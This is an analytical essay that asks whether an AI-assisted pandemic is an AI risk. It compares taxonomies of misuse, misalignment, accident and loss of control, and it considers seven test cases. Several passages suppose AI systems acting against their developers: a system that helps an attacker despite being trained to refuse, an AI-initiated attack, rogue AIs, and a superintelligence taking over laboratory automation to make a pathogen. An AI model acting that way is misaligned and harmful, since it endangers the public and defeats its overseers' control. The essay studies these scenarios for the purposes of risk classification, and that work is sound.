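# Does an AI-assisted pandemic count as an AI catastrophe? What makes a risk an AI risk

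## The question, the basic terms and seven test cases

An AI-assisted pandemic is one that people deliberately cause with help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Nobody has documented one, but the possibility concerns both biosecurity specialists, who try to prevent and contain dangerous disease outbreaks, and AI safety specialists, who study how AI systems might do serious harm.

Suppose a small group consults an AI system about starting an epidemic, then starts one that kills millions of people. A biosecurity specialist would see this as a biological catastrophe, since it involves a pathogen, a release and an outbreak that health services failed to stop. An AI safety specialist might also see it as an AI catastrophe, because AI developers try to keep their systems from giving this kind of help. Whether it was one, the other or both depends on what makes a risk an "AI risk", and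 people who use that phrase often don't define it.

### The Statement on AI Risk

The best-known sentence on the subject has this ambiguity. It comes from the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published on 30 May 2023. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...". They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors who study pandemics.

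On the most natural reading, AI is one risk and pandemics are another, and the AI-assisted pandemic has no obvious home. But the wording allows a second reading, on which extinction "from AI" could come by way of a pathogen and "pandemics" means the ones in which AI plays no part. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, seems to have had something like this in mind. In an email that reporters quoted in CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics*, he wrote of numerous pathways to large-scale risk from AI, and his first example was malicious people who use AI to design bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. The Center for AI Safety takes the same line in its longer overview of AI risks, where engineered pandemics come under "malicious use", the first of four headings. (The others are the AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs.)

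None of this shows that the center contradicted itself. According to the preamble, as quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the Statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. Hundreds of people can sign one sentence without agreeing on how the extinction would come about, so nobody can cite the Statement as evidence for either way of counting.

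Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026 that its reporters privately ask almost every AI leader which AI risk worries them most, and that almost all name a killer pathogen. A month earlier, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who had all signed the 2023 Statement, signed an open letter about AI-derived bioweapons. Unattributed private conversations are weak evidence about how likely such an attack is, and Axios calls the scenario plausible rather than likely. They are better evidence that people who run AI companies call such an attack an AI risk.

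### Risk, misuse, misalignment and loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a common reference for the basic terms. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. The report defines a *risk* as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and a *hazard* as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. For example, work with a dangerous virus is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how likely the virus is to escape and how many people it would then kill.

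The phrase "AI risk" could mean several things. AI might make a pandemic more likely by enabling more people to cause one, or more severe by making the pathogen or the response worse. Or the hazard might be an AI system's own activity.

*Misuse* is harm that a person intentionally causes using an AI system. Bengio and colleagues call it malicious use. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the system may work exactly as designed while the harmful intent is entirely human.

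*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people intend, but it is unclear which people count. Bengio and colleagues allow the intentions to be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If a system helps an attacker even though its developer trained it to refuse, it does what its user wants but what almost everybody else does not want. Measured against the developer's intentions, much misuse would therefore also be misalignment. Grey and Segerie separate the two by reserving "misalignment" for harm that occurs despite good human intentions. This is a sensible convention, but someone who doesn't follow it will classify the same event differently.

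Bengio and colleagues use *loss of control* for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Misalignment, which is a property of a system rather than a situation, makes loss of control more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since the operators may notice the misalignment and switch the system off.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

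Writers on AI risk agree much less about the word *catastrophe*. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The researchers counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at roughly 10% of the world's population affected, or some 800 million people today, with eventual recovery still possible.

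These thresholds are so far apart that a large historical pandemic can fall between them. Grey and Segerie give the 1918 influenza as an example of a catastrophe, and its 50 to 100 million deaths are at least fifty times the survey's threshold. But those deaths were only about 3 to 6% of a world population of just under two billion, so the influenza passes the 10% mark only if "affected" includes people who fell ill and recovered. An outbreak that killed very few people but shut down trade for a season could also be a catastrophe in the survey on cost alone. Saeri and colleagues concede that their criteria may not be equally severe, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

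An *existential* risk is worse still. Grey and Segerie use the term for threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential, either because everyone dies or because of a lasting condition such as a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. The 2023 Statement concerned extinction, so most pandemics that would count as catastrophes in the Delphi survey fall far short of it. Laws and company policies set their own thresholds. A probability of "AI catastrophe" is therefore close to meaningless unless the threshold for catastrophe is given as a figure.

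### Seven cases

The seven cases below differ in the role AI plays but have roughly the same outcome. Each ends in a pandemic that kills several million people, which meets the survey's threshold for a catastrophe.

1. *Unaided attack.* A group deliberately causes a pandemic and uses no AI at any point.
2. *Substitutable help.* The group consults an AI system, but gets from it only what a library would have given them.
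3. *Decisive help.* The group succeeds with an AI system's help and would have failed without it.
4. *Delegated attack.* People set the goal, and AI agents (systems that use tools and carry out complex tasks with little or no human oversight) do most of the work.
5. *AI-initiated attack.* An AI system sets out to cause a pandemic that no human wants.
6. *Laboratory accident.* Well-meaning scientists use AI in their research, and a pathogen from that research leaks.
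7. *Worsened outbreak.* A natural epidemic kills far more people than it would have, because AI-driven misinformation undermines the response or an AI monitoring system fails to raise the alarm.

Only substitutable help, decisive help and the delegated attack are AI-assisted pandemics in the strict sense, in which people want the harm and use AI to cause it. The unaided attack is a control, since any definition of "AI catastrophe" that included it would be useless. A definition that included every attack whose planners had ever opened a chatbot would be little more useful.

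Most of the factual argument is about whether AI's help is substitutable or decisive. The answer depends on *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds beyond what people could already do by other means. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Much of the relevant information is already on the internet, but AI systems let novices find it and put it in context faster, and can supply some of the practical know-how that people normally pick up only in a laboratory. Researchers test how much AI adds in uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet, usually on harmless stand-in tasks. One recent study found that a system without safeguards helped substantially. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they used small samples, possibly unrepresentative participants, and models that soon went out of date. In April 2026, experts at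 the International Dialogues on AI Safety took a firmer view, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), warning that improving AI capabilities are lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires.

Even a very good uplift study would not settle which of the two cases a real attack belonged to, because it measures how much AI helps people on average. To call the help decisive, an investigator would have to know that these particular attackers would have failed without it. A real group might well have had substitutable help with one step and decisive help with another.

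The delegated and AI-initiated attacks could look much the same from outside, since software does most of the work in both. They differ in whether any person wanted the result. But people play a part even in the AI-initiated attack. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: the system has the necessary capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and humans have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

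In the laboratory accident, nobody intends harm, so it is not misuse. It need not be misalignment either, because the AI system may have done just what the scientists asked. Laboratories have also had leaks without AI; the Center for AI Safety cites the accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk. In the worsened outbreak, AI makes the epidemic more severe but does not start it. The misinformation in this case could come either from a propagandist who means to do damage or from a system that gets its facts wrong.

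### Cause, blame and prevention

Much of the disagreement over such cases comes from treating three questions as one: what caused the event, who is to blame for it, and who should work on preventing the next one. Grey and Segerie, for example, write, "We categorize AI risks by causal responsibility to understand intervention points". This links cause to prevention, but most readers will also take "responsibility" to imply blame.

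Saeri and colleagues are more careful. They asked their experts how responsible different actors are for addressing each risk, and they split responsibility into capability (who can address the risk), obligation (who should) and causal influence. The split is useful, but the study defines causal influence in two ways. In the paper, actors have causal influence if the harm happens when they fail to act. On the study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it is the extent to which an actor causes or contributes to the harm. A health agency that overlooks an outbreak clearly has causal influence under the first definition, but it is doubtful whether it does under the second. None of the three parts covers blame in the ordinary sense, which people assign after the fact.

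Questions about cause, blame and prevention can have different answers in the same case. If the AI system's help was decisive, the system is one of the causes, because there would have been no pandemic without it. Most people would still blame the attackers first. Whoever was to blame, the developer could have blocked the help, and a health agency could have caught the outbreak early. If the help was substitutable, the system made no difference to the outcome, but a company that monitors requests for signs of misuse might still have been the first to notice the plot. So AI companies could have a duty to watch for attacks that would be possible without AI.

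MIT quotes one Delphi panellist who separates blame from prevention in much this way, using social media as a comparison. The panellist argues that individuals are responsible for the misinformation they share, but that the platforms are the best place to intervene and should get most of the attention. Across the survey's 24 risks, the panel assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies.

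The label also doesn't determine the remedy. Under "malicious use", the Center for AI Safety recommends strict controls on access to AI systems with biological capabilities, legal liability for developers, and early detection of pathogens through wastewater monitoring. Wastewater monitoring would work just as well against the attack carried out without AI.

### What hangs on the label

Forecasts of AI risk depend heavily on which catastrophes are counted. The essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates a probability of about 12% that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. It attributes about half of that to loss of control and the other half to everything else, including engineered pandemics and nuclear wars that AI makes more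 likely or worse. These figures are subjective judgements, and the exact numbers should not be relied on. Still, two people who agree about what is going to happen could report different levels of AI risk, 6% if they count only loss of control and 12% if they count everything.

The Delphi results have a related problem. Axios reports that the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, assuming efforts at mitigation, at 12% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12% for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. But Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that AI help with a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both" categories. Both categories also include cyberattacks, among other things, so neither figure is a forecast of an AI-assisted pandemic.

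If a statute requires AI developers to guard against catastrophic risk, their duties also depend on how it defines that risk. They may have to plan for AI that gives people decisive help in causing a catastrophe, or only for systems that escape control. The Center for AI Safety favours strict liability, which would go further and make developers legally responsible for misuse that other people intended.

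The question also matters for funding. The essay on AGI-related catastrophes is addressed to Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, which it describes as concerned mainly, within AI, with misaligned systems that seek power. The essay urges Open Philanthropy to look into safeguards against AI-exacerbated pandemics and nuclear war too, arguing that such threats cross the usual boundaries between fields. A funder with separate budgets for AI and biosecurity would have to decide which one pays for the pandemic safeguards.

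## Where published risk taxonomies place an AI-assisted pandemic

Researchers have published dozens of risk taxonomies, which sort the risks from AI into named categories, and a funder unsure which budget should pay for pandemic safeguards could consult them. Almost all of the best-known ones put the decisive-help case, in which a group causes a pandemic with an AI system's help and would have failed without it, under "misuse" or a near-synonym. The people who compile these taxonomies therefore generally treat it as an AI risk.

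The fact that AI risk taxonomies include AI-assisted pandemics is weaker evidence than it seems that such pandemics are AI risks. People who list the risks from AI decide what to include, usually without much argument, before they sort it. The taxonomies are therefore a better guide to what kind of AI risk an AI-assisted pandemic might be than to whether it is one. They also sort risks by different principles, so a case that looks simple under one can look odd under another.

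### Accident, misuse and structure

The simplest scheme has two categories, accident and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this division a prevailing approach in the field. They described misuse risk as "the possibility that people use AI in an unethical manner", most clearly when their motives are malicious. They described accident risks as "harms arising from AI systems behaving in unintended ways", as when a self-driving car misunderstands its surroundings and crashes.

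Decisive help is a very clear case of misuse. The laboratory accident is harder to place. It isn't misuse, and if the AI system did exactly what the scientists asked, it isn't an accident under these definitions either, though it is one in the ordinary sense of the word.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's more general complaint was that both categories concern only the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policymakers who look only at that step will choose remedies that act on it, such as ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for the culprit. The chain is often much longer. In early 2018, for example, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had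 switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

The two authors therefore proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how AI changes the incentives and surroundings in which people act, and how those incentives in turn affect the way people build and use AI. Analysts who think in terms of misuse or accident focus on one agent, such as a malicious user or a hasty engineer, whose different behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. Those who think structurally assume that the risk would often have stayed about the same whatever that agent did. The authors suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

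Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant structure as a further set of questions about any risk, including those that "might look initially like straightforward cases of accidents or misuse", rather than as a third category beside those two. Decisive help fits that description well. Their questions include whether a technology produces dual-use capabilities, ones that serve both good and harmful ends, that could easily spread, and whether it creates trade-offs between a system's performance and its safety. Suppose a dozen companies sold systems that could give decisive help, each afraid that stricter safeguards would lose it customers. Arresting one group or correcting one company's safeguards would then barely reduce the risk, and the eventual pandemic would be misuse at the last step, with structural causes earlier on. If there were only one such system, from one careless developer, the structural questions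 would add much less.

### An objection to the pair

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger attacked the distinction more bluntly in a 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is existential risk). He argued that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who researched, developed and deployed the technology, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. Calling it misuse, he wrote, suggests that those people had nefarious purposes and got precisely what they wanted, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are just somewhat selfish and will trade some existential risk for a large personal benefit. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural in this sense, much like climate change.

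Krueger's argument applies only partly to a pandemic that kills several million people. The attackers in the decisive-help case want mass death, so "misuse" describes them accurately, but the word leaves out the developer. If a company knew that its system could give this kind of help and released it anyway because a rival was about to do the same, the pandemic was, for the company, a foreseeable result of a decision it made for other reasons. That is the pattern Krueger describes, so he may be right about the developer even where he is wrong about the attackers.

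Much of the discussion under the post was about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the word tends to invite blame when a company deploys a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and hold Boeing responsible for them, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but worried that such a framing makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that everyone calls Three Mile Island an accident, and that the official commission with that word in its name still assigned plenty of blame. It seems clear that the word has different connotations for different readers, which is a good reason for a taxonomy not to rely on it to convey fault.

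For the pandemic case, the more important disagreement is about whose intentions count. Byrnes wanted to keep a distinction between an AGI that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does things they never wanted. He would call every bad outcome of the second kind an accident, however negligent people had been. Rob Bensinger drew nearly the same line, asking whether the developers intended the result. Both were thinking of AGI catastrophes in which the plans that matter belong to the developers or whoever switches the system on. If a stranger got decisive help from a chatbot in starting a pandemic, it would count as an accident under their test, because the developer never wanted the system to give such help. It would be misuse under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, because the user acted with malice.

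Evan Murphy, who also joined the discussion, would reserve "misuse" for cases where an AI system is aligned with its operators and the operators have bad aims. This definition gives the expected answer when the AI's help is decisive, and Krueger agreed with it "somewhat".

Bensinger also suggested a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to become a dictator with AI's help but fails to align the system, he would call the result an accident, because what people wanted to do with an AI doesn't matter if they can't do it. Under this rule, a delegated attack, in which people set the goal and AI agents do most of the work, could be either misuse or an accident. A group that wanted a global pandemic and got one has misused AI, but if it wanted a small local outbreak and its agents produced a global one, the result might be an accident by Bensinger's reasoning.

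By the end of the exchange, Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy for existential risk. His example was a war in which both sides use AGI to win and humanity dies in the crossfire. Neither side's generals intended that outcome, and he wouldn't necessarily call it misuse. A commenter, zeshen, defended the two terms on practical grounds, comparing AI to guns. Better safety protocols prevent people from mistaking real guns for props, legislation and security address school shootings, and better international relations might reduce the use of guns in war. Krueger answered that AI is very unlike guns. That may be true, but a difference in remedies is probably the best reason to keep separating misuse from accidents.

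### Sorting by cause, accountability and remedy

Later schemes have more categories. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the four headings that the Center for AI Safety has adopted and links each to a kind of cause: intentional for malicious use, environmental or structural for the AI race, accidental for organizational risks, and internal for rogue AIs, where the difficulty is controlling a technology more intelligent than its makers.

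"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" defines malicious use as "malicious actors using AIs to cause large-scale devastation", and the first hazard it discusses under it is bioterrorism. It cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens, and assumes that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people. It argues that AI assistants could raise that number by orders of magnitude, which would raise the risk by orders of magnitude as well.

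The proportionality is doubtful because it requires that the people AI newly enables be as likely to attack as existing experts, and that only a lack of skill stand in their way. They could be more or less likely to attack, since years of scientific training might or might not weed out would-be attackers. Still, the argument explains why Hendrycks and colleagues count bioterrorism as an AI risk even though they attribute it to human intention. On their account, AI changes how many people can act on that intention.

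The same pandemic can fall under more than one of the paper's headings. The paper discusses theft of an AI system by malicious actors under organizational risks, so a pandemic that attackers caused with a stolen model would fall under both that heading and malicious use. If competition had led the company to neglect its security, the pandemic would also fall under the AI race. The chapter on malicious use even includes a research team that openly releases an AI system for biology in the hope of saving lives, and thereby makes it available to someone who wants a weapon. This overlap doesn't undermine the paper's purpose, which was to identify "risk sources that warrant intervention", since several different interventions could have prevented the same pandemic. But anyone who wants to count catastrophes by heading would need a rule for choosing among the headings, which the paper doesn't provide.

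Deliberately releasing an uncontrolled AI agent to do damage also counts as malicious use, even if the agent does everything afterwards. The AI-initiated attack belongs under rogue AIs because no human wants the outcome. Human intent therefore determines the category under this scheme, and it makes little difference whether the AI system served as a tool or acted as an agent.

*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, sorts risks by accountability, using the questions "whose actions lead to the risk, are the actors unified, and are they deliberate?" In the decisive-help case the attackers are unified and deliberate, so the event belongs with deliberate harm. The same questions also apply to everyone else involved. A single developer that released a dangerous system is unified but didn't aim at a pandemic, while a dozen competing developers that each made such systems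 a little more available are neither unified nor aiming at one. Critch remarks that most technical papers on societal-scale risk have concentrated on the misalignment of a single advanced system, and that extinction could come about in other ways. He also grants that many exhaustive taxonomies are possible, and thinks one is most useful when it reveals new risks or practical approaches to safety. By that standard, accountability is a good sorting principle for an AI-assisted pandemic, since it draws attention to people who did not want the pandemic but helped make it possible.

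A 2025 Google DeepMind paper on the technical safety of AGI sorts risks by the kind of remedy each would need, into four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a user gets the AI system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that the developer didn't intend, and in a mistake it does so unknowingly. This clears up the confusion in the LessWrong discussion. Misuse and misalignment both go against the developer's intentions, but they differ in whether the harmful aim belongs to the user or to the AI system. Decisive help to an attacker is therefore misuse. A system that helps an attacker despite its training to refuse is harder to classify. If it recognises what the attacker is planning, the case could count as both misuse by the attacker and misalignment in the system.

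The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks under three main headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues therefore separate the two, as nearly everyone does, but regard both as risks from AI.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,725 entries from 74 taxonomies and frameworks, which were found through a systematic literature search and suggestions from experts. The typical framework covers only about 8 of the repository's 24 categories of risk.

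To decide what to include, the team took a definition of AI risk from the Society for Risk Analysis, which covers the possibility of "an unfortunate occurrence associated with the development or deployment of artificial intelligence". The word "associated" easily covers a pandemic in which AI gave decisive help, but it would also cover one in which the help was substitutable. A broad definition suits a catalogue, whose compilers would rather include too much than miss something, but it is of little use in deciding whether a particular pandemic was an AI catastrophe.

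The repository has two separate classifications. For the one that Slattery and colleagues call the Causal Taxonomy, they coded each entry on three questions:

- *Entity:* does a decision or action by humans cause the risk, or one by an AI system?
- *Intent:* is the harm an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal?
- *Timing:* does the risk occur before or after the system's deployment?

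Each question also allows the answer "other", and each entry gets exactly one answer per question. Decisive help would most obviously be coded as human, intentional and post-deployment, but it also fits the journal article's definition of "other" under entity, which includes any risk that arises from "human-AI interaction rather than either agent alone". It fits by definition, since the group would have failed without the AI system, which would have done nothing on its own. The project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, defines "other" more narrowly, as some other reason or an ambiguous one, so a coder working from it would more likely choose "human". Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning risks to either humans or AI is a simplification, and they haven't yet tested whether independent users would code the same risk the same way.

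Of the entries it could code, the repository's team attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans (37% in another passage of the same article), and put 21% under "other". Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. The balance has moved since 2024, when the repository was smaller and MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, reported 51% for AI and 34% for humans. These figures are shares of entries in other people's lists, so an author who divides misuse into ten varieties adds ten times as many entries as one who treats it as a single risk. As the team points out, the figures don't measure likelihood or severity.

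Slattery and colleagues suggest, as an example, that regulators could address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards. This would be a mistake in cases where AI gives a terrorist decisive help. Training would not make the terrorist use AI responsibly, but a technical standard that made AI systems refuse dangerous requests might have stopped the attack, even though its cause is coded as "human". Anyone who uses the causal code to choose a remedy has to look at the particular case first.

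Three answers preserve more information than one label, and the researcher Ze Shen Chin extends the idea with a seven-dimension scheme.

The repository's other classification, the Domain Taxonomy, sorts risks by type of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Decisive help fits two of these subdomains. The first, in the domain "Malicious actors and misuse", covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, including the use of AI systems to develop chemical or biological weapons. (It is number 4.2 in the journal article but 4.3 on the website.) The second is subdomain 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", in the domain "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". It covers systems whose abilities, such as weapons development, could cause mass harm because of malicious people, misaligned AI or a failure in the system.

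One subdomain covers people using AI to develop a weapon, while the other covers a system's dangerous capabilities, which can exist for years without anybody using them. A single pandemic could easily involve both. AI companies rely heavily on capabilities when they set the thresholds in their safety policies, because a developer can test what its system can do more easily than it can find out who will use it.

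The other test cases are spread across more categories. The AI-initiated attack falls under AI that pursues its own goals. The worsened outbreak could fall under false information, deliberate disinformation or a lack of robustness, depending on what went wrong. The laboratory accident doesn't fit naturally into any category unless the scientists relied too much on the AI system.

### Two estimates for one danger

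In a Delphi survey, Saeri and colleagues asked experts from 37 countries to attach probabilities to these categories, using the repository's 24 subdomains as the list of risks. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Apart from one question about their overall concerns, participants rated only the risks on which they claimed relevant knowledge, so 84 rated weapons and cyberattacks and 120 rated dangerous capabilities.

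For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. The top level began at the survey's threshold for a catastrophe (for example, more than 1 million deaths). Each expert did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

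Without new mitigation, the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9–26.4%) and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1–27.5%). With mitigation, both fell to 12%, and the probability for misaligned AI fell by 8 percentage points to 9%. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new mitigation, and all 24 more than a 5% chance with it. When participants chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk, and 21.6% included dangerous capabilities.

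There are good reasons to doubt the absolute numbers. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no particular record as forecasters, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research in which such specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled generalist forecasters. They also note that estimates from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, though these used a far higher threshold of 800 million deaths. The two scenarios were deliberately vague, so one expert may have imagined much stronger mitigation than another. The researchers present the results as a summary of what experts believe.

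The overlap between categories is a more basic problem for placing the AI-assisted pandemic. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues try to separate the two leading risks. They put harm that requires a human to wield AI as a weapon under weapons and cyberattacks, and harm that could come about through any of misuse, misalignment or accident under dangerous capabilities. By that rule, decisive AI help would belong under weapons and cyberattacks, but the same footnote allows AI help with a bioweapon in both categories. The supplementary material describes the 24 categories as designed to be mutually exclusive, because the study needed experts to rate clearly distinct risks. Slattery and colleagues, who made the categories, write that the domains are not mutually exclusive.

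At least some of the panel counted misuse under dangerous capabilities. One expert, explaining why that risk remains high, wrote, "Even with safety measures in place, the potential for catastrophic misuse remains." An expert worried mainly about bioweapons could have expressed that worry under both headings or divided it between them. The nearly identical estimates are consistent with heavy overlap but don't prove it, because different groups rated the two risks and both categories are so broad. Since the categories may overlap, the estimates of 21.5% and 21.0% can't be added to give a 42.5% chance of catastrophe.

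In their discussion, Saeri and colleagues group weapons and cyberattacks with dangerous capabilities and misalignment, as risks in which the AI system is the "proximate enabler". They argue that action by users or by companies further down the supply chain would come too late or on too small a scale to prevent the worst harms. The repository's domains separate these risks, placing weapons with fraud and propaganda under malicious actors, and misalignment under system safety. If the question is who should act, an AI-assisted pandemic may have more in common with loss of control than with an email scam, even though someone causes it deliberately.

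### The placements side by side

None of these taxonomies classifies risks by how much difference the AI system made. The MIT repository's definition of a weapons risk begins with "using AI systems to develop" a weapon and includes no condition about whether the attackers could have managed without them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI will enable more people to cause devastation, but their definition covers malicious actors who use AI for this purpose whether or not they needed it. Most of the entries in the right-hand column below would therefore be the same if the attackers could have got equivalent help elsewhere.

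| Taxonomy | Sorting principle | Where decisive help falls |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe: accident and misuse, plus structure | The last step in the causal chain, then the incentives behind it | Misuse, possibly with structural causes |
| Byrnes's and Bensinger's replies to Krueger | Whether the developers intended the outcome | Accident, if one applies the test to systems that strangers use |
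| Hendrycks and colleagues | Kind of cause: intentional, structural, accidental or internal | Malicious use |
| Critch | Accountability: whose actions, whether unified, whether deliberate | Deliberate harm by a unified group |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Kind of remedy needed | Misuse |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunctions or systemic risks | Malicious use |
| Slattery and colleagues: Causal Taxonomy | Entity, intent and timing | Human (or "other"), intentional, post-deployment |
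| Slattery and colleagues: Domain Taxonomy, also used by Saeri and colleagues | Type of hazard or harm | Both weapons and cyberattacks (under misuse) and dangerous capabilities (under system safety) |

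## AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Published taxonomies mostly treat decisive help to an attacker as misuse, and misuse as one kind of AI risk. A stricter rule would exclude misuse by counting a catastrophe as an AI catastrophe only if AI was the agent in it and not a tool. Under this rule, an epidemic that a group planned with a chatbot's help is a biological catastrophe caused with modern equipment, just as a fire that someone set with a lighter is classified as arson regardless of the lighter. A pandemic that an AI system started against everyone's wishes would be an AI catastrophe.

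How the rule applies depends on what "agent" means. An AI system could be the agent because it *has the goal* of causing harm, either as an end or as a step towards something else. It could also be the agent because it *chooses the means* to a goal that somebody else set, or only because it *carries out the steps*, for instance by placing orders or operating equipment. A lone human poisoner fits all three descriptions, so in everyday life people rarely have to say which one makes someone an agent. The distinction matters more for AI systems because they often fit only one or two.

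### Torres's framework

*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) develops the contrast between agents and tools for existential catastrophes in general. A tool is "any technology that an agent could use to achieve its ends". An agent is anything that can choose its own actions in the world, whatever it is made of. Torres argues that a catastrophe needs both, since an engineered pandemic, for example, requires someone to engineer it. A world with warlike inhabitants and one technology that could wipe them out would be more dangerous than a world with peaceable inhabitants and many such technologies, but someone who looked only at the technologies would conclude the opposite. IEET (2016), the institute that publishes the journal, made the same point by saying that a person facing a gun would want to know about the holder as well as the weapon.

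*Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (Torres, 2016) is a poor foundation for the agent-only rule. Torres complained that scholars had studied dangerous tools but neglected the people who might use them, and wanted them to study both. In an AI-assisted pandemic, the attackers are the agents and the AI system is one of their tools, but it doesn't follow that the risk belongs to only one or the other. Torres also hedged the claim that tools need agents, allowing for "one or two exceptions" without naming them.

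Torres treats narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks, as a tool, and thinks an AI system becomes an agent once it reaches human-level intelligence. This seems to conflict with the definition of an agent as something that chooses its own actions, because a dog can do that without being as intelligent as a person. Even a superintelligent system would need tools. Torres's examples include a system that takes over automated processes in biology laboratories to make a pathogen, and one that exploits narrow AI systems to disrupt the economy. So AI could be both the agent and a tool in the same catastrophe.

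A catastrophe can also have more than one agent. If programmers deliberately made a superintelligence hostile to humanity, Torres would count them as agents of the catastrophe too, though not as its proximate cause. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) later added the question of who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened, which need not be whoever acted last. The agent-only rule gives no way to choose between a human agent and an artificial one when both are present.

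### Sorting by whose agency is at work

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, allow that AI can become an agent by degrees. Even a self-driving car, they note, has the main goal of reaching a destination and keeps setting itself smaller goals on the way. They classify catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by where the agency lies: with humans, with the AI, in the relationship between the two, in the interaction of many agents, or nowhere. They consider only human extinction and the end of civilisation, which are far worse than the outcomes in the seven test cases, but their way of sorting catastrophes works at any scale.

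Their table lists AI-assisted weapons in several places. It puts AI in dangerous biotechnology under human terror, and AI that helps people develop other weapons of mass destruction under "tool AI", in the part for risks without agency. A more powerful system that shares the aims of malevolent humans goes under the relationship between humans and AI, where the example is a doomsday weapon for global blackmail. Decisive help could go in either of the first two places, and the delegated attack fits best in the third.

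Turchin and Denkenberger count all of these as catastrophic risks of AI. They use agency to classify AI risks, not to decide what counts as one. They even include catastrophes that happen because AI is absent or fails to act, which would cover the version of the worsened outbreak in which a monitoring system raises no alarm.

Turchin and Denkenberger sort risks this way because they think the location of agency indicates where to aim prevention, whether at scientists, states, society or the AI itself. They think most effort should go to the main contributor to an accident. This can easily go wrong, as their own example shows. They wrote before investigators had traced the fatal Uber crash to the disabled emergency brake, and concluded that the car needed to get better at recognising pedestrians. The location of agency also doesn't determine who is to blame. If an AI system pursued goals its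 makers never intended, they would blame the safety researchers, or the organisation that had neglected safety research.

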